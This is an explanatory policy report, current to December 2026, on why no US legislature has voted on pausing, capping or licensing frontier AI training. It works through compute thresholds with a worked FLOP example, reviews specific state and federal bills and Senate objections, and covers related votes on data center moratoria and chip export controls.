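# Why No US Legislature Has Voted on Pausing or Capping Frontier AI Training

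## What a vote to pause or cap AI training would be

As of early December 2026, no US legislature, federal or state, appears to have held a floor vote on a binding measure to halt the training of the most powerful AI models, cap the computing power used to train them, or require a license before training starts. California, New York and Illinois have enacted milder laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

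People who want AI to advance more slowly often speak of "pacing", a term that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, considers vague because it could cover many different policies. "Pacing" could mean a law that forbids a training run or one that delays the sale of the finished product, and a legislator might well support one and not the other.

### Training, and why laws measure it in FLOP

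A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train it, the developer starts with nearly random weights, feeds the model text and other data in batches, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce that error. Thousands of specialized chips repeat this process for weeks or months. Further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The result is a file that the developer can test, sell access to, or keep for internal use.

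Almost all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers, and one such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of operations that go into a model is its training compute. FLOP measures a total, like the distance a car has covered, while FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, measures a chip's speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mixes up the two by describing the unit in those bills as operations "per second", which would make it a measure of speed rather than total compute.

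There are two common ways to work out the total, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, sets out both. One starts from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice, and by the running time. The share, or utilization, is typically 30–50% in large runs, because memory and network connections hold the chips back. Take a run with the following inputs, which are round figures for illustration and describe no actual model:

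- 100,000 chips
- a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip
- 40% utilization
- 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The other way is to calculate from the size of the model and the amount of training data. If every weight takes part in every step, training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Two are for making the prediction, and four are for working out the corrections to the weights. A model with a trillion weights that went through 58 trillion tokens once would need 6 × 10¹² × 5.8 × 10¹³ operations, again about 3.5 × 10²⁶.

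OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, so the imaginary run is about 17 times larger. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Laws and bills tend to set their compute thresholds in this range. The imaginary run would cross 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day and 10²⁶ on its twenty-ninth.

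Compute appeals to lawmakers largely because a developer can calculate the planned total before training begins, whereas nobody knows quite what a model can do until training is well along. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favor of being able to pause AI development, recommends compute thresholds because regulators can measure compute and intervene early. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. A fixed threshold in a statute may also become outdated, because as methods improve, developers need fewer operations to get the same ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses this objection, raised by the researcher Sara Hooker.

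Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports for GPT-4, and it classes such estimates as "speculative", meaning they could be too high or too low by a factor of up to about 31. For GPT-4, that range runs from below 10²⁴ to above 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which includes both of the usual thresholds. Any law based on training compute therefore depends on the developer's own records, or on inspectors who can see them.

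### Halts, caps and licenses

Whether a bill with a compute threshold such as 10²⁶ operations is a cap depends on what it does to developers who cross the threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes on extra duties, such as evaluating the model, but may continue training. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, likewise uses 10²⁶ operations to define which models it covers, according to the July summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The table applies six kinds of law to the imaginary run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

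| Measure | What it is | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt (pause, moratorium) | A legal ban, temporary or permanent, on training models above some level | It never starts, or it stops where it is |
| Compute cap | A legal upper limit on the training compute of one model, or on the computing power a developer may use | With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per model, it ends on day 29 |
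| Training license | Government permission that a developer needs before training begins | It waits for the permit |
| Release license | Government permission that a developer needs before deploying or selling a finished model | It runs for all 100 days, and the finished model waits |
| Recall power | Authority to order the shutdown of a model already in use | It runs, the model goes on sale, and an order may follow |
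| Transparency law | A duty to publish safety plans and report incidents | It runs, the model goes on sale, and the developer files the documents |

Only a halt, a cap and a training license restrict training itself. Under the other measures, the trained model exists whatever the government decides later. The company's staff may be able to use it internally, including to help build its successor, and a thief can steal it. A release license might still discourage training, since a developer that expects a refusal may not want to pay for the run, but the developer would remain legally free to train.

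Halts and caps overlap. A permanent ban on training above 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, is a cap. People tend to say "halt" or "pause" when the ban would end once some condition is met, or when it depends on what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, proposes that governments postpone AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they have proper safeguards, potentially for decades.

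A cap can limit either the total computation used to train each model or the computing power a developer may use at once. The first kind forbids the large run outright, while the second only makes it take longer. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, the imaginary run would reach the same total in 1,000 days instead of 100.

Actual bills mix these categories. The bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has issued safety rules, and then require approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That is a training halt followed by a release license. Companies would also have to submit plans before development, which would amount to a training license only if the department could reject a plan.

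Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a release license, judging by its description in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft also described there, is harder to classify. It would not itself impose a cap, but it would let an office in the Commerce Department impose one by limiting the inputs to frontier development or how fast capabilities grow. Rep. Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill would create a recall power by letting Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

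### How a bill moves through a legislature

A member introduces a bill by filing it, which in Congress requires no one else's agreement. Some texts circulate earlier as announcements or discussion drafts. The chamber then refers the bill to a committee, a small group of members who may hold hearings, rewrite the text, and vote on whether to send it on. Most bills in Congress never get past this stage. Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by September 17.

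In a floor vote, the whole chamber decides. In a voice vote, members call out aye or no together and the presiding officer judges which side won, so individual votes aren't recorded. In a roll call, the clerk records each member's vote by name, and in Congress one-fifth of those present can insist on one. In the US Senate, opponents can usually delay a vote on a bill by prolonging debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it.

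A senator may also ask for unanimous consent to pass or advance a bill without a recorded vote, and a single objection defeats the request. Sen. John Kennedy tried this in September 2026 with a bill for an AI "kill switch". The Express Tribune's headline, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), could easily mislead readers into thinking the Senate had voted the bill down. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on October 1 that an AI safety bill from Sen. Mark Warner had also met a Republican objection.

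A bill that passes one chamber normally goes to the other (Nebraska has only one), and both must pass the same text. The governor or president can then sign or veto it, and the legislature can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds majority. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which was stricter than the state's later law. A bill's text can also change late in the process. CSIS notes that the first version of New York's frontier AI bill required developers to undergo outside evaluation, but the version the governor signed did not. Readers therefore need to check what a bill contained on the day of the vote, not just what its sponsor first announced.

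Finally, a chamber can adopt an advisory resolution, which records an opinion or urges somebody else to act. Such a resolution may get a full roll-call vote, but it would not bind AI developers.

### What counts as a vote

Under a strict test, a vote to pause or cap AI training is a whole chamber's decision on a binding text that would stop training, limit it, or require permission for it. The text could be a bill or an amendment, and the vote would count even if the measure failed or never became law. Passage by unanimous consent would count, as would a voice vote, although a voice vote would not record how each member voted. A procedural roll call would count if it decided the outcome for the text, as a failed motion to end debate often does. A bill that authorizes an agency to set a cap, as the SAFE draft would, should also count because it would let an official limit training against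 the developer's will.

The test is strict because in a floor vote every member faces the same text at the same time, and the result has consequences. A committee vote shares some of these features, but it involves only a few members, whom party leaders may have chosen for their views. An advisory resolution lets members express worry about AI without binding any company. A blocked unanimous consent request shows that a sponsor wanted action and at least one senator did not, but it doesn't show what the rest thought. All of these are evidence about what legislators want, and an honest account has to report them, but none is a floor vote on pausing or capping AI training.

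The word "moratorium" can also mislead. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. That moratorium would have kept states from regulating AI developers, which is close to the opposite of halting training.

Even with a clear test, the finding that no such vote has taken place is more certain for Congress than for the states. The states have 99 legislative chambers between them, and their legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years. An overlooked vote on a single amendment in any of those chambers would refute the finding.

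### Reading a vote that never happened

Economists call the preferences we can infer from people's choices "revealed preferences", an idea that goes back to Paul Samuelson in the 1930s. Someone who says she prefers apples, but takes the orange whenever a shop offers both at the same price, has revealed a preference for oranges. If the shop never stocked apples, she had no choice between the two, so we can infer very little about her preference from the oranges she bought.

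A roll call on a training halt would be a choice of this kind, though an imperfect one, because members trade votes, follow their party, and sometimes vote for a bill they dislike knowing it will fail. Still, a count of 30 to 70 would be hard to attribute to these motives alone. Without a vote, outsiders can't tell whether most members oppose a halt and its sponsors see no point in pressing the matter, most would support one but the leaders who control the schedule will not bring it up, or most have never formed a view. Press reports from September 2026 do not settle the question. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of three AI bills in Congress. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the Sanders and Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Congress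 that had struggled to agree on much less sweeping rules.

The absence of a vote can be weak evidence that a majority opposes a measure, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that leaders bring to the floor one in ten of the measures that a majority supports and one in fifty of those it opposes. The chance of seeing no vote is then 90% if the majority is in favor and 98% if it is against. An observer who initially puts the probability of majority opposition at 50% should, after seeing no vote, raise it to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90), or about 52%. The result would be higher if leaders reliably scheduled whatever the majority wanted, so it depends heavily on how a particular chamber sets its agenda.

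One of the eleven bills that Saxena counted would have required transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, and in mid-September it was waiting for the House floor along with the others. Because the House had not voted on that bill either, its failure to vote on a training halt does not by itself show a particular aversion to restraint. The three states are a better test because their legislatures took up frontier AI and passed transparency laws. The lack of a vote on a training halt is stronger evidence of such an aversion there, provided that someone in those legislatures had proposed one.

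## What US legislatures have been asked to vote on

A California assemblyman proposed a pause in AI training in May 2023, and a New York assemblyman proposed licenses for advanced AI that October. Neither proposal reached the floor, and nothing comparable has turned up in Illinois. New Hampshire's House did hold a floor vote on a broad AI bill in February 2026. These three measures are the most promising places to look for a vote that would refute the finding that no US legislature has voted on pausing or capping frontier AI training.

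### California's six-month pause

On May 4, 2023, Bill Essayli, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, introduced Assembly Joint Resolution 6 (AJR 6). It urged the federal government to impose an immediate moratorium of at least six months on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time (CalMatters, *AJR 6*, 2023).

Most of the preamble comes nearly word for word from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had published that March. The letter quotes OpenAI's view that it may at some point be important to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and replies, "We agree. That point is now." Essayli kept the reply, so the California legislature would have been formally agreeing with OpenAI if it had adopted the text.

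The threshold would have been hard to apply because the resolution gave no figure in FLOP and no test of ability, and outsiders had only rough estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Federal officials would have had to define the threshold themselves. A press release from the Office of Assemblyman Bill Essayli, *AJR 6 Urges U.S. Congress, President to Pause AI Development* (2023), described a pause on developing AI systems in general, but the resolution covered only those above GPT-4.

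The Assembly referred AJR 6 to its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on May 11, 2023, and nothing happened afterward. Plural Policy's bill-tracking page, *AJR 6* (2023), shows no votes, so even the committee seems never to have voted on it. Adoption would not have bound any developer, because the resolution only asked the federal government to act.

Other AI resolutions did move in California that year. One by Sen. Bill Dodd, which did not call for a halt, passed the state Senate 33–0 and received final approval in August (LegiScan, *CA SCR17*, 2023). Another, which got as far as the state Senate's Judiciary Committee, expressed support for the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines, one of which is that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals (CalMatters, 2023). The legislature therefore had time for AI resolutions, so a lack of time does not explain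 why AJR 6 failed. The committee may have disliked the idea of a halt. But AJR 6 also had only one sponsor, from the minority party, and such resolutions often die in committee whatever they propose. Dodd's resolution had 61 Democratic and 4 Republican sponsors.

A reader who mixed up resolution numbers could also mistake Senate Joint Resolution 6 (SJR 6) for the AI resolution and wrongly conclude that California had voted for a pause. SJR 6, which Sen. Anna Caballero introduced in the same session, deals with the discharge records of veterans dismissed under "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", the military's former policy on gay service members. A committee approved it 4–0 in April 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA SJR6* (2023), and California Target Book's *SJR 6* lists it as "chaptered", meaning that the legislature adopted it and the state filed it.

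### New York's licensing bill

Assemblyman Clyde Vanel introduced the New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2023) on October 27, 2023. The bill applies to "high-risk" systems, which it defines as those able to cause significant harm to people's liberty, finances, health or privacy, among other things. Whether it amounts to a training license depends on when a developer would need the license. A person would need a license to operate most of these systems in the state, and the duty to register would begin only once a system was in active use.

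Under that rule, a developer could complete the hypothetical training run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and apply for a license afterward, so the bill mainly creates a release license. It might reach somewhat further than an ordinary release license because it requires a license for operation rather than sale, which could cover a model that a company uses only internally.

The bill lists ten kinds of system that would always count as high-risk, including software that influences medical diagnosis, steers vehicles, scores credit or profiles people for advertising. It has no compute threshold, so a small credit-scoring program would need a license as soon as a bank began using it, while a far more powerful model still in training would not.

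In four places, however, the bill does reach into development:

- A developer of autonomous weapons would need a license before starting and would have to describe the project to New York's secretary of state, who could order it to stop.
- Nobody could develop certain prohibited systems at all, such as those using subliminal techniques likely to cause harm, unless the state authorized and supervised the work.
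- If a system already in use looked high-risk and its creators had not registered it, the secretary could make them stop developing it until a review was complete.
- The Department of State could write regulations on "licensure of the development" of high-risk systems.

The last of these matters most for frontier models. Another clause would require the department to write rules to prevent the creation of systems that could cause substantial harm without justification. With those two powers, a determined secretary of state could probably have set up a training license without further legislation, although a developer would no doubt have challenged it in court. Under the strict test, a floor vote on this bill would therefore refute the finding.

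No such vote appears to have taken place. New York State Assembly's *A08195 Summary* lists no matching bill in the state Senate, so the 2023 version was far from becoming law. Vanel reintroduced it on January 27, 2025, with two co-sponsors (New York State Assembly, 2025). The latest action on the new version's tracker page, LegiList's *A 3356* (2025), is from January 7, 2026, when the bill was in the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee. If it does not pass before the legislative term ends at the close of 2026, Vanel will have to introduce it a third time.

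New York offers better evidence than California that legislators preferred the milder option. Vanel's bill sat in committee during the same term that the legislature passed the frontier transparency bill, which the governor later signed. But Vanel's bill would have put hospitals, banks, carmakers and advertisers under a new licensing system, along with a few AI companies, so a legislator could have wanted a permit requirement for the largest training runs and still thought this a bad bill.

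### New Hampshire's floor vote

House Bill 1725 did reach the floor, where the New Hampshire House voted by voice on February 19, 2026, that it was "inexpedient to legislate", the state's term for killing a bill. The committee had recommended this 16–0, according to the New Hampshire House of Representatives' *HB1725* (2026). The committee also put the bill on the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial items that the House normally decides together, without debate.

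The bill would have required companies and state agencies to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system. It would also have set up a seven-member advisory council and a program for supervised testing of new systems. One clause would have banned developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or for purposes such as social scoring or manipulating people into harming themselves. But a developer without those aims could have trained a model of any size without a permit.

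The official cost estimate also suggests that the bill was modest. The state's Department of Justice expected to need one more attorney and one investigative paralegal, at about $235,000 a year. The Department of Information Technology warned that full implementation would require a new statewide body to oversee AI, but neither agency described anything like a licensing office for frontier models.

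The floor vote on HB 1725 concerned AI regulation, but not a halt, a cap or a training license. A loose headline could easily misreport it as a vote against restraining AI. *HB1725* (2026), a page on the bill from the advocacy group NH Cornerstone, lists seven public submissions, five of them in favor, which suggests that few people on either side saw much at stake.

New Hampshire's House is unusual because committees have to report on every bill and the full chamber then votes on it. Leaders there cannot quietly leave a bill in committee, as happened in California. Any one of the 400 representatives could file a bill to halt training and be fairly sure of a floor vote, even if the bill was rejected by voice vote in a batch with a dozen others. If nobody has filed one, the lack of a vote in that chamber is due to a lack of proposals and has little to do with leaders' control of the agenda.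 Voting on every bill also makes New Hampshire a likely place for an overlooked vote, or for a first one.

### Bills in Congress

The furthest-reaching halt proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, may not have been formally introduced. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced it as "forthcoming" on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. That day, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar presented the bill on September 23, and Roll Call reported that it did not yet have a number. A bill normally receives its number on introduction, and the chamber cannot refer it to a committee before then.

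As of early December 2026, no number, committee referral or hearing for Sanders and Casar's bill has come to light. Sanders's separate bill to halt data center construction received a number, S. 4214, and went to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 25, the day he introduced it, according to CongressDocket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Publicity is therefore a poor guide to how far a bill has moved. If Sanders and Casar never filed their bill after September 23, no committee received it, so no committee chair could have blocked it.

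The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a compulsory federal testing program for advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations, according to CongressDocket's summary. It would not cap training. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. Legisletter's tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), shows no later action and lists only one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor. Nearly a year after the referral, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

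There is no known floor vote on Sen. Schiff's MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and a chamber cannot vote on it until a member introduces it.

The House has voted on other kinds of AI bills. By the end of February 2026 it had passed at least four, including the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act and the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act. Judging by their titles, none would restrict training. But the eleven bills that Saxena counted included regulation of developers much milder than a pause or cap, and it was still waiting for a vote in mid-September.

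### The two objections in the Senate

In September 2026, two senators asked the full Senate for unanimous consent to act immediately on AI bills. Kennedy made the first request on September 16, for his AI Emergency Button Act. Stanciuc had written on September 15 that Kennedy would introduce the bill the next day, so Kennedy seems to have asked the Senate to advance it on the day he filed it, before any committee could have examined it.

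The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. Kennedy stressed that the company, not the federal government, would decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune. The bill would place no restraint on training, and it would not create a recall power, since no official could order a shutdown.

Sen. Rand Paul, a Republican like Kennedy, objected, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing a broad requirement. He asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch into software that analyzes drug prescriptions, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy turned this down because another study could mean more delay. A senator could share Paul's objection to a hasty, open-ended mandate and still support a carefully drafted limit on the largest training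 runs.

Warner made his request on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on September 29. Belmore quotes Warner's office as saying that Sen. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Even if part of the bill would have delayed the release of some models, the blocked request would not count as a vote on pausing or capping training.

The other 98 senators did not have to take a position, so the two objections do not amount to a Senate decision against regulating AI. If nobody had objected to Kennedy's request, the Senate could have advanced a kill-switch bill without a recorded vote, which would have revealed just as little about support for a training halt.

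After that, little time remained before the midterm elections, and Warner expected Congress to be away until after November 3. On September 28, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections. On December 4, the headline of Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described aims for the future. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so a sponsor who wants a later vote will have to reintroduce it.

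### The record and the claim that survives

The table gives the furthest stage found for each measure as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Body | Halt, cap or license? | Furthest stage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJR 6 (2023) | California Assembly | Halt, but advisory only | In committee from May 11, 2023; no vote |
| Advanced AI Licensing Act (2023, 2025) | New York Assembly | Mainly a release license; could lead to a training license | In committee, January 7, 2026 |
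| HB 1725 (2026) | New Hampshire House | None of these | House killed it by voice vote, February 19, 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | Halt, then a release license | Public launch, September 23, 2026; no bill number |
| SAFE AI Act | US House | Would let an agency set a cap | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | US Senate | Release license | No floor vote |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | US Senate | None of these; compulsory testing | In committee from September 29, 2025 |
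| AI Emergency Button Act | US Senate | None of these; kill switch in the company's hands | Paul blocked consent, September 16, 2026 |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | US Senate | A safety bill, by press description | Cruz blocked consent, September 29, 2026 |

The only floor vote in the table is New Hampshire's, on a bill that would not have limited how powerful a model anyone could train. California's legislature also passed S.B. 1047 in 2024, which the governor vetoed, but that bill set safety conditions for developers and did not require a permit to train. American legislators have therefore voted on binding rules for frontier AI, and they have also been asked to pause it.

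As of early December 2026, there is no known floor vote in Congress or any state legislature on a binding measure that would halt the training of frontier models, cap their training compute, require a license before training starts, or let an agency do any of these things. Congress has almost certainly held no such vote, because the bills are few and reporters follow them closely. State legislatures probably haven't either, but that is less certain.

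## Votes on data centers and chips

AI training requires advanced chips and a data center, a building that supplies thousands of chips with electricity and cooling. No legislature is known to have voted on limiting training itself, but two state legislatures voted in 2026 to temporarily stop new large data centers, and Congress is close to voting on a ban on selling the best AI chips to China.

### Maine and New York

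Maine's bill, LD 307, would have barred state agencies and towns until November 1, 2027 from approving any data center that draws 20 megawatts or more. It passed the House 79–62 and the Senate 21–13, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026), and cleared the legislature on April 14. The sponsor, Rep. Melanie Sachs, wanted time to write rules before the industry outgrew them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill also created a 13-member council to study where data centers should go. Its stated purposes, which did not include addressing any danger from AI itself, were to protect electricity customers, the grid and the environment, and to keep economic development responsible.

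Gov. Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24, although she agreed that a moratorium was appropriate. In her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), she wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center at a former mill in Jay, which she expected to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. On April 29 the House voted 72–65 to override her, according to *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* (Budion, 2026). The override failed because it needed two-thirds, or 92 of those 137 votes. The vote split largely along party lines, with most Republicans backing the veto (The Maine Wire, 2026). But the governor and most of the House both favored a pause on large data centers and disagreed only about exempting the Jay project.

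New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4. The bill would impose a one-year pause on new permits for data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill, complained that large technology companies had been writing their own rules for such projects. The pause would not apply to sites already approved or under construction (My Hometown Today, *NY lawmakers pass one-year moratorium on large data centers*). On September 2 the bill was still awaiting Gov. Kathy Hochul's decision (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*), and no later signature or veto is known.

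New York has a moratorium in force, but the legislature did not vote for it. Governor Hochul imposed it by executive order on July 14, Fortune (2026) reported. It covers only data centers of 50 megawatts or more, and she cited utility bills and natural resources as reasons for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). The order lasts at most a year and ends sooner if the state finishes its new standards. No other state had a statewide moratorium in force at the time, according to Quartz (2026).

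Lawmakers in at least a dozen states have proposed data center moratoria, but most of these "have not gotten far", according to Newsday. Arizona enacted a three-year moratorium in June, but it only stops new sales-tax breaks for data centers (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). Developers can still build there without the new tax breaks.

### The federal moratorium bill

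The sponsors of the federal moratorium, Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, instead presented S. 4214 and its House companion as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders' office. The findings at the start of the bill quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, as well as the 2023 open letter that supplied most of the preamble to California's AJR 6. Other findings concern job losses, and one concerns a Louisiana data center that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

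S. 4214 would stop developers from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country, according to the bill's text from the U.S. Government Publishing Office. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with densely powered server racks or liquid cooling. The ban would end only when Congress passed laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release
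- spread the economic gains from AI to workers and prevent job losses
- protect electricity customers, the climate and local communities from new data centers
- expressly end the moratorium

The first condition is a release license, so the construction ban would partly be a way to pressure Congress into creating one. The bill would roughly freeze the total computing power in American data centers, without limiting how much any one company may use. Developers could keep training in existing data centers, so it would not halt training. Still, a floor vote on the bill would be the closest Congress has come to voting on a cap.

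As of early December 2026, neither chamber is known to have held that vote. In March, E&E News reported that even other progressives weren't "rushing to join" Sanders. Support has grown since then. In June, Rep. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium, citing data centers' energy needs, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. In November, after Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, Rep. Jim McGovern and several colleagues urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). McGovern is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most major bills reach the floor. Rep. Chellie Pingree, who joined him, spoke about energy prices, the grid, air and water.

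Hawley, a Republican, has also called for a data center moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) connected his call to Republican losses in the midterms and quoted the economist Matt Hasan, who doubted that a coalition "demanding accountability" was also ready to halt construction nationally.

### The electricity-cost bill

The bill Congress did vote on, the Ratepayer Protection Act, was far milder. The House passed it 417–3 on September 16, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. It would require states to consider a standard under which data centers and other very large users pay for the grid upgrades they make necessary. States would have to begin within a year and finish within two, but could then reject the standard. The bill would not limit the number, size or power use of data centers.

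Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reported on September 17 that Sen. Jon Husted, a Republican, had asked the Senate to pass the bill quickly, but an objection blocked his request. On September 30, a motion to take up the bill failed 57–43, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats voted for the motion, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

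The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted a law making data centers cover their own costs, which Democrats had proposed in the GRID Savings Act. It would therefore be a mistake to count the 43 as opponents of regulating data centers. The Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of blocking the House bill to deny Republicans a win before the election. Both parties claimed to be on the side of people with high electricity bills, and neither party's votes are much evidence of its views on slowing AI.

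### Chips for China

Congress has gone further in limiting computing power abroad through export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods to certain foreign buyers or require them to get permission first. The AI OVERWATCH Act, from Sen. Jim Banks, would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the US government still allows into China case by case.

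In July, Banks got his bill into the Senate version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). It was one of three China-focused export measures that senators wanted in the NDAA. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described this step as an escalation in the technology rivalry between the two countries. The Senate's defense bill had just failed a procedural vote, 50–46, when 60 votes were needed. Most Democrats withheld their support because of the Iran war, according to *Democrats block NDAA with wind permitting language* (Picon, 2026), so the result is not evidence of what senators thought of the chip measures.

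By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's version was still the one from its Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 3 Sen. Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled support for including the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three, and Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval needed. As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

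Even if the defense bill passes, the vote will be poor evidence of members' views on chips. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, and a member may vote for one mainly because of military pay or a local shipyard. The inclusion of the three measures does show that the leaders of both chambers are comfortable with them.

These controls would restrict training compute only for developers in the countries they cover. An American developer could still train a model of any size. If chips are in short supply, the controls might even help American developers, since the chips Nvidia is barred from selling to China would probably go to other buyers, many of them American. World training compute could then stay about the same, with more of it in the United States.

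### How much a one-state moratorium would slow a training run

The imaginary run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use 100,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, the run needs 140 megawatts, well above the limits in both Maine and New York. A site just under 20 megawatts could power about 14,000 of these chips and would take 700 days to do the same work. A site just under 50 megawatts would take 280 days.

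The table shows the delay under a one-year freeze on new permits in one state. A developer that could use only a new, small site in New York would face a serious delay, but developers usually have better options.

| Where the developer planned to train | Delay to the run |
|---|---|
| A data center already operating, in any state | None |
| A New York site that the legislature's bill exempts because construction has begun | None |
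| A new site in the state, with an equally good site available elsewhere | Little or none |
| A new site in the state, when the best alternative would open four months later | Four months |
| A new site in the state, with no alternative | Up to a year, or longer if the state then refuses a permit |

The last case is the least likely for a frontier developer, which can usually give its most important run its best computers. It would sooner take chips from less valuable work, such as smaller experiments. The freeze would also take effect slowly. A site that needs a permit today might not open for two years, so the freeze would not affect next month's training runs.

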